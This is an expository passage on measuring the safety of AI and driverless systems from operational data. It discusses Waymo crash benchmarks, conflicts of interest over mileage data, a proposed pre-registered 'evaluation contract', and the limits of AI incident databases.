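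Better evidence requires knowing how much a system was used. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison still depends on whether the human benchmark covers similar roads and conditions. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in them takes hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo also owns the mileage data, so the people best able to do the calculation have an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues ask for open methods and, where feasible, independent replication, rather than excluding them.

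They propose an "evaluation contract", a statement that evaluators write before using operational data to compare systems. It specifies the capability being compared, the amount of use, the conditions, how events are recorded, and who controls the data and the choice of comparison. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tried it on a real system. It would be harder to apply to general-purpose AI, where nobody may know the total amount of use. According to Rao and colleagues, existing databases of AI incidents each apply their own criteria, and a workshop participant complained that the incidents in them depend heavily on news coverage.

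Incident reports are useful mainly for discovering kinds of failure that nobody thought to test. A single report that the tool ignored an image stored upside down isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but the hospital then knows what to search for in its log.
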